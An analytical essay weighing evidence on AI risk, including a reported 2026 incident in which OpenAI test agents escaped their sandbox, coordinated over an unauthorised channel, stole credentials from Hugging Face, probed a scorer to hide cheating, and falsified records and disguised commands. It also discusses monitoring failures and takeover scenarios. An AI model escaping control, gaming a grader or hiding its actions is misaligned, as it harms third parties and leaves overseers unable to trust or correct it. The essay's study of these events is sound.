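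Even with these doubts, Grok produced sexualized images very quickly and on a very large scale. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* puts the rate at 190 a minute. X restricted the feature on 14 January, more than two weeks after the start of the Center's study period, and the separate Grok app reportedly continued to undress people in images. For a child or a woman whose classmates or colleagues see such an image, the harm can be serious and lasting, but it can't be measured in deaths or dollars. No number of these images would amount to a catastrophe under SB 53, because the law counts only deaths, serious injuries and property damage.

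### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, several OpenAI models broke out of their test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was testing the models on hacking problems from a benchmark called ExploitGym, and had reduced their safeguards to measure their full ability. Some of the problems may be impossible to solve. The models were supposed to be isolated from the internet and mostly from one another.

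OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to investigate the attack on Hugging Face. They identified about 1,200 agents (separate running copies of AI models) that had exchanged messages through an unauthorised channel. About 700 of these agents joined the attack, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*.

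The attack lasted about four and a half days, from 9 to 13 July. Hugging Face recovered records of some 17,600 actions, about one every 22 seconds, and most of them failed. The agents obtained passwords and other credentials and took control of some servers. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the company's finding that the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets that appeared to be related to the test. The agents also reached accounts at four other online services. Hugging Face had to rebuild the affected servers and replace the credentials, but found no evidence of tampering with the public models users download.

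Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that AI-assisted monitoring detected the intrusion, which had spread over a weekend. The company contained the attack before it knew who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

OpenAI took longer. It says in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that agents kept gaining access to its own research systems until 19 July, when a security alert led it to investigate and begin stopping the tests. It connected the activity to Hugging Face the next day. One of its teams had noticed unauthorised messages and internet access in late May, but the people who handled a related security problem in early July did not understand how significant this was.

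METR and Redwood found that the agents had already worked out how to produce the answers to their test, and attacked mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could hide their cheating from it. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check for that kind of cheating. Hugging Face's earlier explanation, that the agents were trying to steal the answers, was therefore at least partly wrong.

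An incident database can easily preserve such early mistakes. The OECD's entry, *Autonomous AI Agent Breaches Hugging Face Infrastructure* (2026), is dated 20 July, the day before OpenAI revealed that its models were responsible.

### Near miss or contained breach

OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot". In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Ajeya Cotra, one of the independent investigators, considers it "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover" compared with the cheating that AI agents were known for six months earlier. She points to the number of agents, their willingness to sacrifice their own tasks for the group, and their attempts to falsify records of their actions. About 7% of the transcripts the investigators examined contained commands disguised as other commands. In August, she expected that within six months agents would be able to sustain a hidden operation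 inside an AI company, and that such an operation could gradually take over the company's development of later models.

The 50% is her sense of how far behaviour has moved towards a takeover, not a probability. Nobody knows how much change a takeover would require in total, or whether the second half would be harder than the first. Her later steps also require the company to keep handing work to systems it fails to monitor.

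Others see the incident as a contained accident. Newport, in *Did OpenAI's New Model Go Rogue*, argues that the hack happened because OpenAI was careless with a system built for hacking. In The Next Web's *The AI that hacked Hugging Face keeps looking less like a mastermind*, security researchers describe the attack as noisy, reliant on old techniques and stoppable. Every destructive command the agents issued to Hugging Face's cloud systems used a setting that only simulates the result. A monitoring system had detected the attack but failed to alert a person quickly enough.

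Newport is right that OpenAI was careless. OpenAI did not apply its usual monitoring to these tests, and it says its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. That estimate is probably a little optimistic, since OpenAI improved the monitoring already knowing what had happened. But Newport wrote before the detailed reports came out and described a single system following an odd plan. The reports describe hundreds of agents that were meant to be separate but divided up the work and tampered with their own records, which is harder to dismiss as unsurprising.

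Whether the incident was a near miss depends on how much would have had to change for it to do great damage. A different target might have been enough. Marius Hobbhahn, head of the safety organisation Apollo Research, says in Scientific American's *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack* that OpenAI was lucky the breach struck another AI company. The same persistence could have disrupted a hospital, even if the agents had not been trying to harm it. A catastrophe on the scale considered in the Delphi study would require much more, such as agents that spread widely, did physical damage and survived attempts to shut them down. There is no evidence that these agents could have done so, and some of them refused to take part in the attack on ethical grounds.

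The incident still matters a good deal for the argument about losing control of AI. Earlier evidence that models act against their developers' wishes came mostly from tests that researchers designed to provoke it. Here OpenAI was testing hacking ability, nobody had planned the misbehaviour, and the agents entered real systems. The models escaped OpenAI's control for days without its knowledge. SB 53 lists escape from a developer's control as one of three routes to catastrophe, though the harm in this case was far below the law's thresholds. The incident does not show that people would be unable to regain control once they noticed.

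### Two fast failures without modern AI

The faulty CrowdStrike update of 19 July 2024 crashed less than 1% of all Windows machines, but the damage was disproportionate because many of them belonged to airlines, banks and hospitals. The insurer Parametrix estimated direct losses of US$5.4 billion for the 500 largest American companies, excluding Microsoft. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days.

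An automated sale of futures contracts that began at 2:32 p.m. on 6 May 2010 helped set off the Flash Crash. Thirteen minutes later, an exchange's automatic safeguard paused trading in those contracts for five seconds. Their price began to recover almost as soon as trading resumed, and most share prices followed. Exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices far out of line with the market.

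| Event | Main harm | Reach | Time until someone or something intervened | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flash Crash | Nearly US$1 trillion off share values, mostly temporary | American stock market | 13 minutes | Within half an hour |
| CrowdStrike update | Over US$5 billion in losses | 8.5 million computers | 78 minutes | Days, often by hand |
| Hugging Face | Stolen credentials, some private data | One company's systems and four outside accounts, plus OpenAI's own systems | About 4.5 days at Hugging Face, 6 more at OpenAI | Rebuilt servers, new credentials |
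| Grok images | Sexual humiliation and abuse | About 3 million images | Over 2 weeks | Impossible for images that others have copied |

The two older failures spread quickly because many institutions were already connected to the same software or market. Neither required an intelligent attacker. They differed most in how easily they could be reversed. Prices can recover as soon as buyers return, and exchanges could cancel the worst trades centrally. Withdrawing the CrowdStrike update prevented further crashes but did not repair the machines that had already crashed, many of which could no longer receive a fix over the internet.

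An AI developer can withdraw a faulty model from its own servers within minutes, much as CrowdStrike withdrew its update. That may be enough if the model has only given bad answers, but if it has deleted records, published private images or changed thousands of customers' systems, withdrawing it only prevents further damage. The NotPetya worm, which was designed to destroy data, did more damage than the CrowdStrike update even though it hit fewer than a tenth as many computers.

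### What four years without a catastrophe prove

Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, no AI system has caused a catastrophe on the scale considered in the Delphi study (a million deaths or US$100 billion in losses). People sometimes cite this as evidence that the danger is small.

Suppose that such a catastrophe has the same chance p of happening each year, and that one year's outcome doesn't affect the next. The chance of four years without one is (1 − p)^4. The largest p that is still compatible with the record at the 95% level makes that chance exactly 5%:

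p = 1 − 0.05^(1/4) ≈ 53%.

At that confidence level, the record therefore rules out only an annual chance above 53%. It is also compatible with a chance of zero, so it does not suggest that the chance is near 53%. A longer record would be more informative.

| Years without a catastrophe | Highest compatible annual chance |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 4 | 53% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 100 | 3% |

To rule out an annual chance of 1% in this way would take 299 years.

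Years without a catastrophe are some evidence that the annual risk is low. Suppose you began by thinking that an annual chance of 1% and one of 10% were equally likely. Four years without a catastrophe have a probability of 96% in the first case and 66% in the second, so the probability of the 1% figure rises only from 50% to about 59%. Those years should change the views of people who expected disaster within a year or two much more than the views of people who think the annual chance is a few per cent.

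The calculation also assumes that people would recognise a catastrophe and trace it to AI, which is doubtful for slow harms such as the gradual loss of human influence. The method fails for extinction because nobody would be left to record it.

Its least realistic assumption is that the chance stays constant. The models of 2023 could not have broken into Hugging Face, so their harmless record is weak evidence about the models of late 2026. The upper limit rises from 53% to about 99% if only the eight months since Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview are comparable with the present. Better safeguards could also have made recent years safer than earlier ones, but we can't tell from the record whether they did.

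### From small incidents to large ones

Researchers could try to estimate the chance of a large incident from the many small ones. For earthquakes and wars, they often use a power law, in which the number of events that kill at least x people is proportional to 1/x^a. The larger the exponent a, the faster events become rarer as the death toll rises.

If AI contributed to 100 fatal incidents a year (an invented figure), the expected number per year that kill at least a million people would be 100 / (1,000,000^a).

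| Exponent a | Expected frequency of an event with a million deaths |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | Once in 10 years |
| 1.0 | Once in 10,000 years |
| 1.5 | Once in 10 million years |

All three rows start from the same 100 incidents. Choosing between them requires reliable data on how quickly incidents become rarer as they get larger, and incident databases do not provide it. Journalists are more likely to cover an accident that kills 20 people than one that kills a single person. If many small accidents go unrecorded, large ones look relatively more common, so the estimated exponent is too low and the extrapolation exaggerates the danger.

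Incident counts can also miss the danger, because large disasters may not be bigger versions of small ones. In 2005 an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 people. BP had taken falling injury rates at its refineries as a sign of safety, but those rates mostly reflected everyday accidents, which have different causes from explosions. Likewise, we can't estimate the chance of an engineered epidemic from the number of robotaxi collisions.

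Small incidents can make large ones less likely by prompting new safeguards. After the Flash Crash, American exchanges introduced automatic limits on sudden price movements in individual shares. OpenAI now monitors the kind of test that led to the attack on Hugging Face. A company that reports few incidents because it hides its small failures may therefore be more likely to have a serious one.

Near misses that share a cause with the feared disaster are more useful than a count of all incidents. METR has collected 44 cases in which leading developers' agents acted against users' wishes, escaped from tests or fabricated results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. METR wants developers to track such cases systematically and to let independent researchers lead or review investigations of the worst ones. If developers also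 published how many tasks their agents had performed, outsiders could tell whether agents were escaping control in a larger share of tasks or doing more tasks.

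## Prominent claims compared with their sources

Two months after the attack on Hugging Face, the head of Anthropic warned that AI agents could soon take over the internet. A senior researcher at the company put the chance of human extinction within ten years above 10%. Millions of people heard these warnings and earlier ones about ransomware, elections and jobs. The table lists the five claims as people usually repeat them, and the biggest gap between each claim and its evidence.

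| Claim as usually repeated | Biggest gap |
|---|---|
| AI drives 80% of ransomware attacks | A count presented as a cause |
| Deepfakes will disrupt the 2024 elections | A capability taken for a harm |
| AI will eliminate half of entry-level office jobs | Something possible taken for something probable |
| AI agents will take over the internet within a year | A conditional forecast without its condition |
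| There is a 10% chance that AI kills everyone within a decade | An opinion taken for a measured frequency |

### 80% of ransomware attacks

Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues (2025) wrote in *Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race*, a working paper from the business school MIT Sloan, that in 2023–2024 "AI drives 80% of the ransomware attacks". Two of the four authors worked for Safe Security, which sells cybersecurity products.

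The paper used records of 2,811 attacks. It labelled eight criminal groups "AI-enabled" and counted all 2,272 attacks by those groups (80.83%), without checking whether any particular attack involved AI. The figure therefore doesn't show that AI drove 80% of the attacks.

The labels were doubtful too. For four of the groups, including LockBit, the largest, the paper's evidence consisted of US government advisories. Gooding (2025), in *Security Community Slams MIT-linked Report Claiming AI Powers 80% of Ransomware*, points out that none of the advisories mention AI. Those four groups carried out 1,707 of the attacks, and without them the share falls to

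(2,272 − 1,707) / 2,811 ≈ 20%.

The web page cited for another group, Akira, only predicted AI-driven attacks in 2025. Siegel and colleagues also described the 2017 worms WannaCry and NotPetya as "AI-powered".

The claim became stronger as others repeated it. Sivesind (2025) wrote in *When Ransomware Meets AI* that AI had "powered" the 2,272 attacks and that the statistic "isn't theoretical". In October 2025 the security researcher Kevin Beaumont publicly criticized the paper, and MIT took it offline by the end of the month. According to Techzine, the school also gave the accompanying blog post a more neutral title.

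The best defence of the claim is that criminals were already using AI to write convincing messages and code, and victims can rarely tell when they do. The true share may therefore have been higher than anyone could prove. Beaumont overstated the opposite case when he wrote that generative AI ransomware "is not a thing", a remark quoted in *MIT Sloan Quietly Shelves A.I. Ransomware Study*. He argued that investigators keep finding the same causes as before, such as stolen passwords and devices without the latest fixes. But AI can help attackers exploit those weaknesses too, so knowing how they got in doesn't show whether they used it.

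### Deepfakes in the 2024 elections

The World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report*, published in January 2024, ranked misinformation and disinformation as the most severe global risk over the next two years, when billions of people were due to vote. The Forum warned that their widespread use "may undermine the legitimacy of newly elected governments". It asked 1,490 experts to choose up to five risks they thought most likely to cause a global crisis in 2024, and 53% chose AI-generated misinformation.

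The survey measured opinion, which was based largely on the fact that AI could by then produce convincing fake voices and pictures for almost nothing. To disrupt an election, a fake must also reach many voters, persuade them, and change their votes or make them reject the result.

Researchers later found few signs of this. The Alan Turing Institute, a British research centre, counted 16 AI fakes that went viral during the UK general election and 11 during the European Parliament and French elections combined. Meta reported that AI content made up less than 1% of the misinformation its fact-checkers identified around major elections that year. Kapoor and Narayanan examined 78 election deepfakes and found that half were not meant to deceive. They judged that people could have made the deceptive ones cheaply without AI.

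These studies counted fakes that somebody had noticed, so they could easily have missed those that people sent each other privately. They also did not measure votes, and Meta had an interest in reporting a low number. The Turing researchers found no evidence that AI had changed an election result, but warned that data on voters' behaviour were too limited to be sure. The studies are strong evidence against widespread disruption, but they can't establish that deepfakes had no effect.

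Defenders of the warning can point out that the Forum wrote "may" and that some people did try to interfere with elections using AI. Two days before New Hampshire's primary in January 2024, thousands of voters received a call in which a cloned voice of Joe Biden urged them not to vote. Within weeks, American regulators banned AI voices in unsolicited automated calls, so the warnings may also have prevented some harm. But nobody has shown that such precautions explain why there was so little harm.

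### Half of entry-level white-collar jobs

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, gave his best-known warning about jobs in an interview that Axios published on 28 May 2025. In Axios' paraphrase, AI "could wipe out half of all entry-level white-collar jobs" and push unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. When Amodei returned to the subject in January, Fortune (2026) used "will" instead of "could", reporting his view that AI "will displace only 50% of entry-level knowledge workers within five years".

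Amodei had no measurements of job losses on that scale. He based his claim on what he expected AI to be able to do soon, and he has predicted AI's abilities better than their effects. In early 2025, for example, he predicted that AI would be writing up to 90% of code within months. Fortune found that this had largely come true at Anthropic, which is not representative of other employers.

The forecast's one-to-five-year window runs from May 2026 to May 2030, so it has not yet failed. But American unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026. To reach even 10% by the deadline, it would have to rise six points in three and a half years, putting about 10 million more people out of work. The last comparable rise without a pandemic came with the financial crisis of 2008, when unemployment rose more than five points in about two and a half years.

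There is no official count of entry-level white-collar jobs. The closest substitute, from ADP payroll records, is the gap for young workers in AI-exposed occupations, which widened from 15% in July 2025 to 19% in June 2026. At that pace it would reach about 36% by May 2030, and some of it may have causes other than AI.

The best argument for taking the warning seriously is that hiring has weakened in the group Amodei named, and that he expects AI's effects to speed up. A linear extrapolation from eleven months of data cannot refute that. But the forecast should keep its original deadline, because it could never be proved wrong if the deadline kept moving. If the five years in Fortune's version start in January 2026, they end eight months later than the original five.

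### Taking over the internet

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) worried that in 6–12 months a swarm "could be capable of taking over the entire internet" through a botnet, a network of hijacked devices that take orders from an attacker. He thought the damage could reach hundreds of billions of dollars.

"Such a swarm" means a group of AI agents more capable than those that attacked Hugging Face but just as ready to act against people's wishes. The forecast therefore depends on developers making agents more capable without making them behave better, an outcome Amodei was trying to prevent by calling for a slowdown. The forecast describes what the swarm could do but includes no estimate of how likely it would be to do it.

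The shortest versions left out most of this. In *Anthropic CEO calls for immediate slowdown in AI development*, Berkowitz (2026) wrote in summary that swarms "could take over the internet as soon as six months from now". AP's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says AI industry needs to give safety measures* (2026) kept "could be capable" and presented the takeover as a danger if the industry did not slow down. Reporters also made the warning milder. In *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios*, Ortutay (2026) reduced the damage to "billions of dollars".

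The warning was based on METR and Redwood's investigation of the Hugging Face attack and on signs that AI progress was accelerating. The investigators studied how one company's agents behaved during a hacking test with reduced safeguards. They did not measure how many computers such agents could seize or how long the agents could keep control of them.

The claim that AI agents could take over "the entire internet" doesn't define "take over". Numa Dhamani of the security company iVerify told Sabin (2026), in *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet*, that the useful question is what the term means in practice. The internet consists of many different networks and technologies, with no central control to capture. Past botnets have also been far smaller than the entire internet. Ifeng's *阿莫迪所说的“僵尸网络”到底有多恐怖？* (2026) ("How frightening is the 'botnet' Amodei describes?") reports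 that the 2016 botnet Mirai peaked at over 600,000 devices. In March 2026, American, German and Canadian authorities acted against four botnets that had infected over 3 million devices in total. If about 20 billion devices are online, those four botnets infected roughly one in 7,000.

Another missing step is getting enough computing power. An ordinary botnet runs on its victims' cameras and routers at almost no cost, but those devices cannot run a frontier model. Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security specialists, told Sabin that companies can cut off a swarm that uses their commercial models, and that running one on open models still requires paying for computing. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, went further and told Ortutay that a spreading swarm is "completely unrealistic", because today's best models need huge data centres. That seems too strong, because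 although serving millions of customers takes a data centre, one copy of a large open-weight model can run on a single server with about eight top-end chips. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of new technologies, suggests that an AI system could rent or hack such hardware and use it to escape its developer's control.

The warning is easier to defend without the words "the entire internet". Rahul Madduluri of the security company Doppel told Sabin that agents would need to compromise only a few widely used software providers to have a global effect, and the CrowdStrike failure supports this. But the warning's figure of hundreds of billions of dollars is more than the US$150 billion that Halstead and Righetti use as a rough upper limit for a computer worm, and at least twenty times their estimate for NotPetya.

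### A greater than 10% chance of extinction

Evan Hubinger leads Anthropic's work on alignment science, which is research on making AI systems act as people intend. On 9 September 2026 he replied on X to a colleague, Jacob Coxon, who had resigned in protest at the race towards superintelligence. Hubinger wrote that AI could kill all humans and added: "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade."

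*Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’* (Maxwell, 2026) reproduces the post and reports that Hubinger considers the risk from existing models low. He worries about future systems that improve themselves until they become far more capable than people. Quoting the 10% as the risk from today's chatbots therefore misrepresents his view. The article's opening sentence also adds the condition "without proper safeguards", which is not in the post. Hubinger seems to have meant an overall estimate that already allows for the chance that safeguards will work.

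Nobody measured the 10% figure for existential risk from AI. Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, objects that many people take "10%" from a lab's alignment lead as an expert estimate, although no field has a record of predicting such events. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, people inside an AI company can use the same figure as shorthand for enormous uncertainty. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel-winning pioneer of AI, has given very different figures himself. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) quotes him as suggesting 10% within 20 years as a figure for governments, and elsewhere as putting the risk above 50%. Hinton has explained that the lower figure takes other people's opinions into account.

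Hubinger's estimate is also high compared with those of other experts. LEAP's median expert gives a 5% chance that AI causes a catastrophe killing a tenth of humanity by 2050, assuming rapid AI progress. Hubinger gives at least twice that probability to a much worse outcome in less than half the time.

The argument that AI could cause human extinction lacks a route from a more capable system to everyone's death, with some evidence for each stage. Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, uses a standard formula in which risk equals hazard times exposure times vulnerability. The exposure is clearly everyone, but the hazard is just "AI", which he considers far too vague for a claim this serious.

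In Hubinger's defence, he called the number personal, and a number is easier to dispute than a statement that extinction "could" happen. Gold's approach of keeping the warnings but dropping the probabilities would hide the difference between someone who means 0.1% and someone who means 30%. It would be better to keep the number and state how much evidence supports it, as Lohn proposes.

Other specialists share Hubinger's concern. Chivers (2026) reports in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* that Paul Christiano, a prominent safety researcher who joined OpenAI's board that week, sees "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control very soon. This agreement adds little independent evidence, because these researchers read the same work and know one another.

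Some critics saw the warnings as marketing, since Anthropic was weeks from selling shares to the public. A financial motive is a reason to check a claim carefully, but it doesn't make the claim false. Coxon, who had just quit his job, denied that it was a stunt.

### Reassurance that goes too far

Reassuring claims can also go beyond their sources. The University College London survey produced a ranking of AI researchers' worries, not a measure of how strong each worry is, so people are wrong to cite it as proof that only 3% of AI researchers worry about extinction.

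Calling AI models safe because of the laboratory trial with novices would also overstate the evidence. The trial did not detect an effect, which does not prove there is none, and its mid-2025 result may not apply to much stronger models.

Low forecasts are also opinions, even when they come from people with excellent records. Superforecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress, so the claim that "the best forecasters think it unlikely" deserves less weight when the forecast depends on AI improving slowly.

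Some sceptics object to other people's probability estimates while assuming one of their own. Sauvik Das of Carnegie Mellon University told ABC News' *What are the top threats posed by AI* (2026) that existential risk gets media hype "disproportionate to its likelihood of happening". He may be right, but nobody has measured that likelihood, and Gold's complaint applies as much to confidently calling the risk unlikely as to confidently putting it at 10%.

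### Evidence that comes too late

People who warn of such harm mainly reply that they are talking about systems that do not exist yet. Bensinger and colleagues, for example, expect human extinction *if* researchers build superintelligent AI with anything like today's understanding of how to control it. The harmlessness of current models does not rebut that prediction. Those who warn of the danger add that only the disaster itself would be decisive evidence, so a government that waits for proof will act too late.

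Amodei wrote in June 2026 that the evidence of AI's power and risks had become "undeniable" only in the previous few months, and gave Claude Mythos Preview as the clearest example. People designing policy before then did not have that evidence.

Gowers (2026), in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, makes a case for acting without knowing the probability. Gowers, a mathematician who had worried more about climate change, joined the advisory panel of a new AI safety institute because he did not know how worried he should be. If mathematicians could lower the chance of extinction by 0.1%, he argues, the expected number of lives saved would be over eight million:

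0.001 × 8.2 billion ≈ 8.2 million.

This calculation is a good reason to study the problem, which costs little, but a much weaker basis for expensive measures, because the 0.1% is also an opinion. If the true effect were a hundred times smaller, the calculation would still give about 82,000 lives, so it could justify almost any proposal. It also leaves out the harm an expensive measure could do elsewhere.

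The reply that the evidence will come too late is strongest for harms that are fast and irreversible, such as an engineered epidemic or an AI system that people cannot shut down. It hardly applies to job losses, because payroll data would show a collapse in hiring while governments could still respond. Even for fast harms, it is only an argument for accepting weaker evidence. If it were an argument for accepting no evidence, it would support every frightening story equally.

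In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei criticised people who had called for extreme action in 2023 and 2024 without the evidence to justify it. By September, AI's growing role in building its successors and the Hugging Face attack had convinced him that the industry must slow down. He still thought that pausing in 2023 would have made little sense, because the models of that time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling later ones.

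*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien, 2026), a review of how the book of the same name had aged after a year, prominently features the same summer's incidents. The incidents are good evidence that AI agents can escape and cooperate against their developers' wishes, but much weaker evidence for the book's conclusion that superhuman AI would kill everyone. That conclusion also requires the agents to defeat all human resistance.

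### How to make warnings testable

The absence of a takeover would not refute a forecast that AI "could be capable" of taking over the internet, because perhaps nobody built the swarm or it never tried. A forecast about the capability itself could be tested by 12 September 2027, when Amodei's twelve months end. Independent testers could check on an isolated network whether agents can copy themselves to new machines, obtain computing power and survive for weeks while defenders try to remove them. The result could inform both sides, since Thickstun told Ortutay that evidence of models copying themselves onto other systems would make the fear more realistic to him.

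The original jobs forecast already specifies a number and a date, 10% unemployment by May 2030. To reach that, unemployment would have to rise by an average of about 0.15 percentage points a month from now on, or 0.44 points every three months, which is more than the 0.3 points that the St. Louis Fed treats as a meaningful three-month rise. If unemployment stays near 4% until the end of 2027, it would then have to rise by about 0.21 points a month, making the forecast harder to believe well before its deadline.

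Testing the ransomware claim requires counting attacks rather than gangs. Investigators could decide what counts as a trace of AI, then examine a random sample of attacks and publish the percentages that show traces, show none, or can't be classified.

Extinction is the hardest case. Ten safe years would be only weak evidence against Hubinger's estimate, since he already gives up to a 90% chance of exactly that. But he could name earlier events that would be more likely if he is right. Suppose you put the chance of eventual extinction at 10%. You think that if we are heading for it, there is an 80% chance that within two years an AI system will escape its developer and resist removal for a month, and otherwise only a 20% chance. (All these numbers are invented.) If it happens, your estimate should rise to

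(0.1 × 0.8) / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2) ≈ 31%,

and if it does not, your estimate should fall to

(0.1 × 0.2) / (0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.8) ≈ 3%.

Sceptics can do the same calculation from a lower starting point. Two people who start at 10% and 0.1% may still disagree afterwards, but if they wrote down the event and their numbers in advance, neither can claim to have expected whatever happened.
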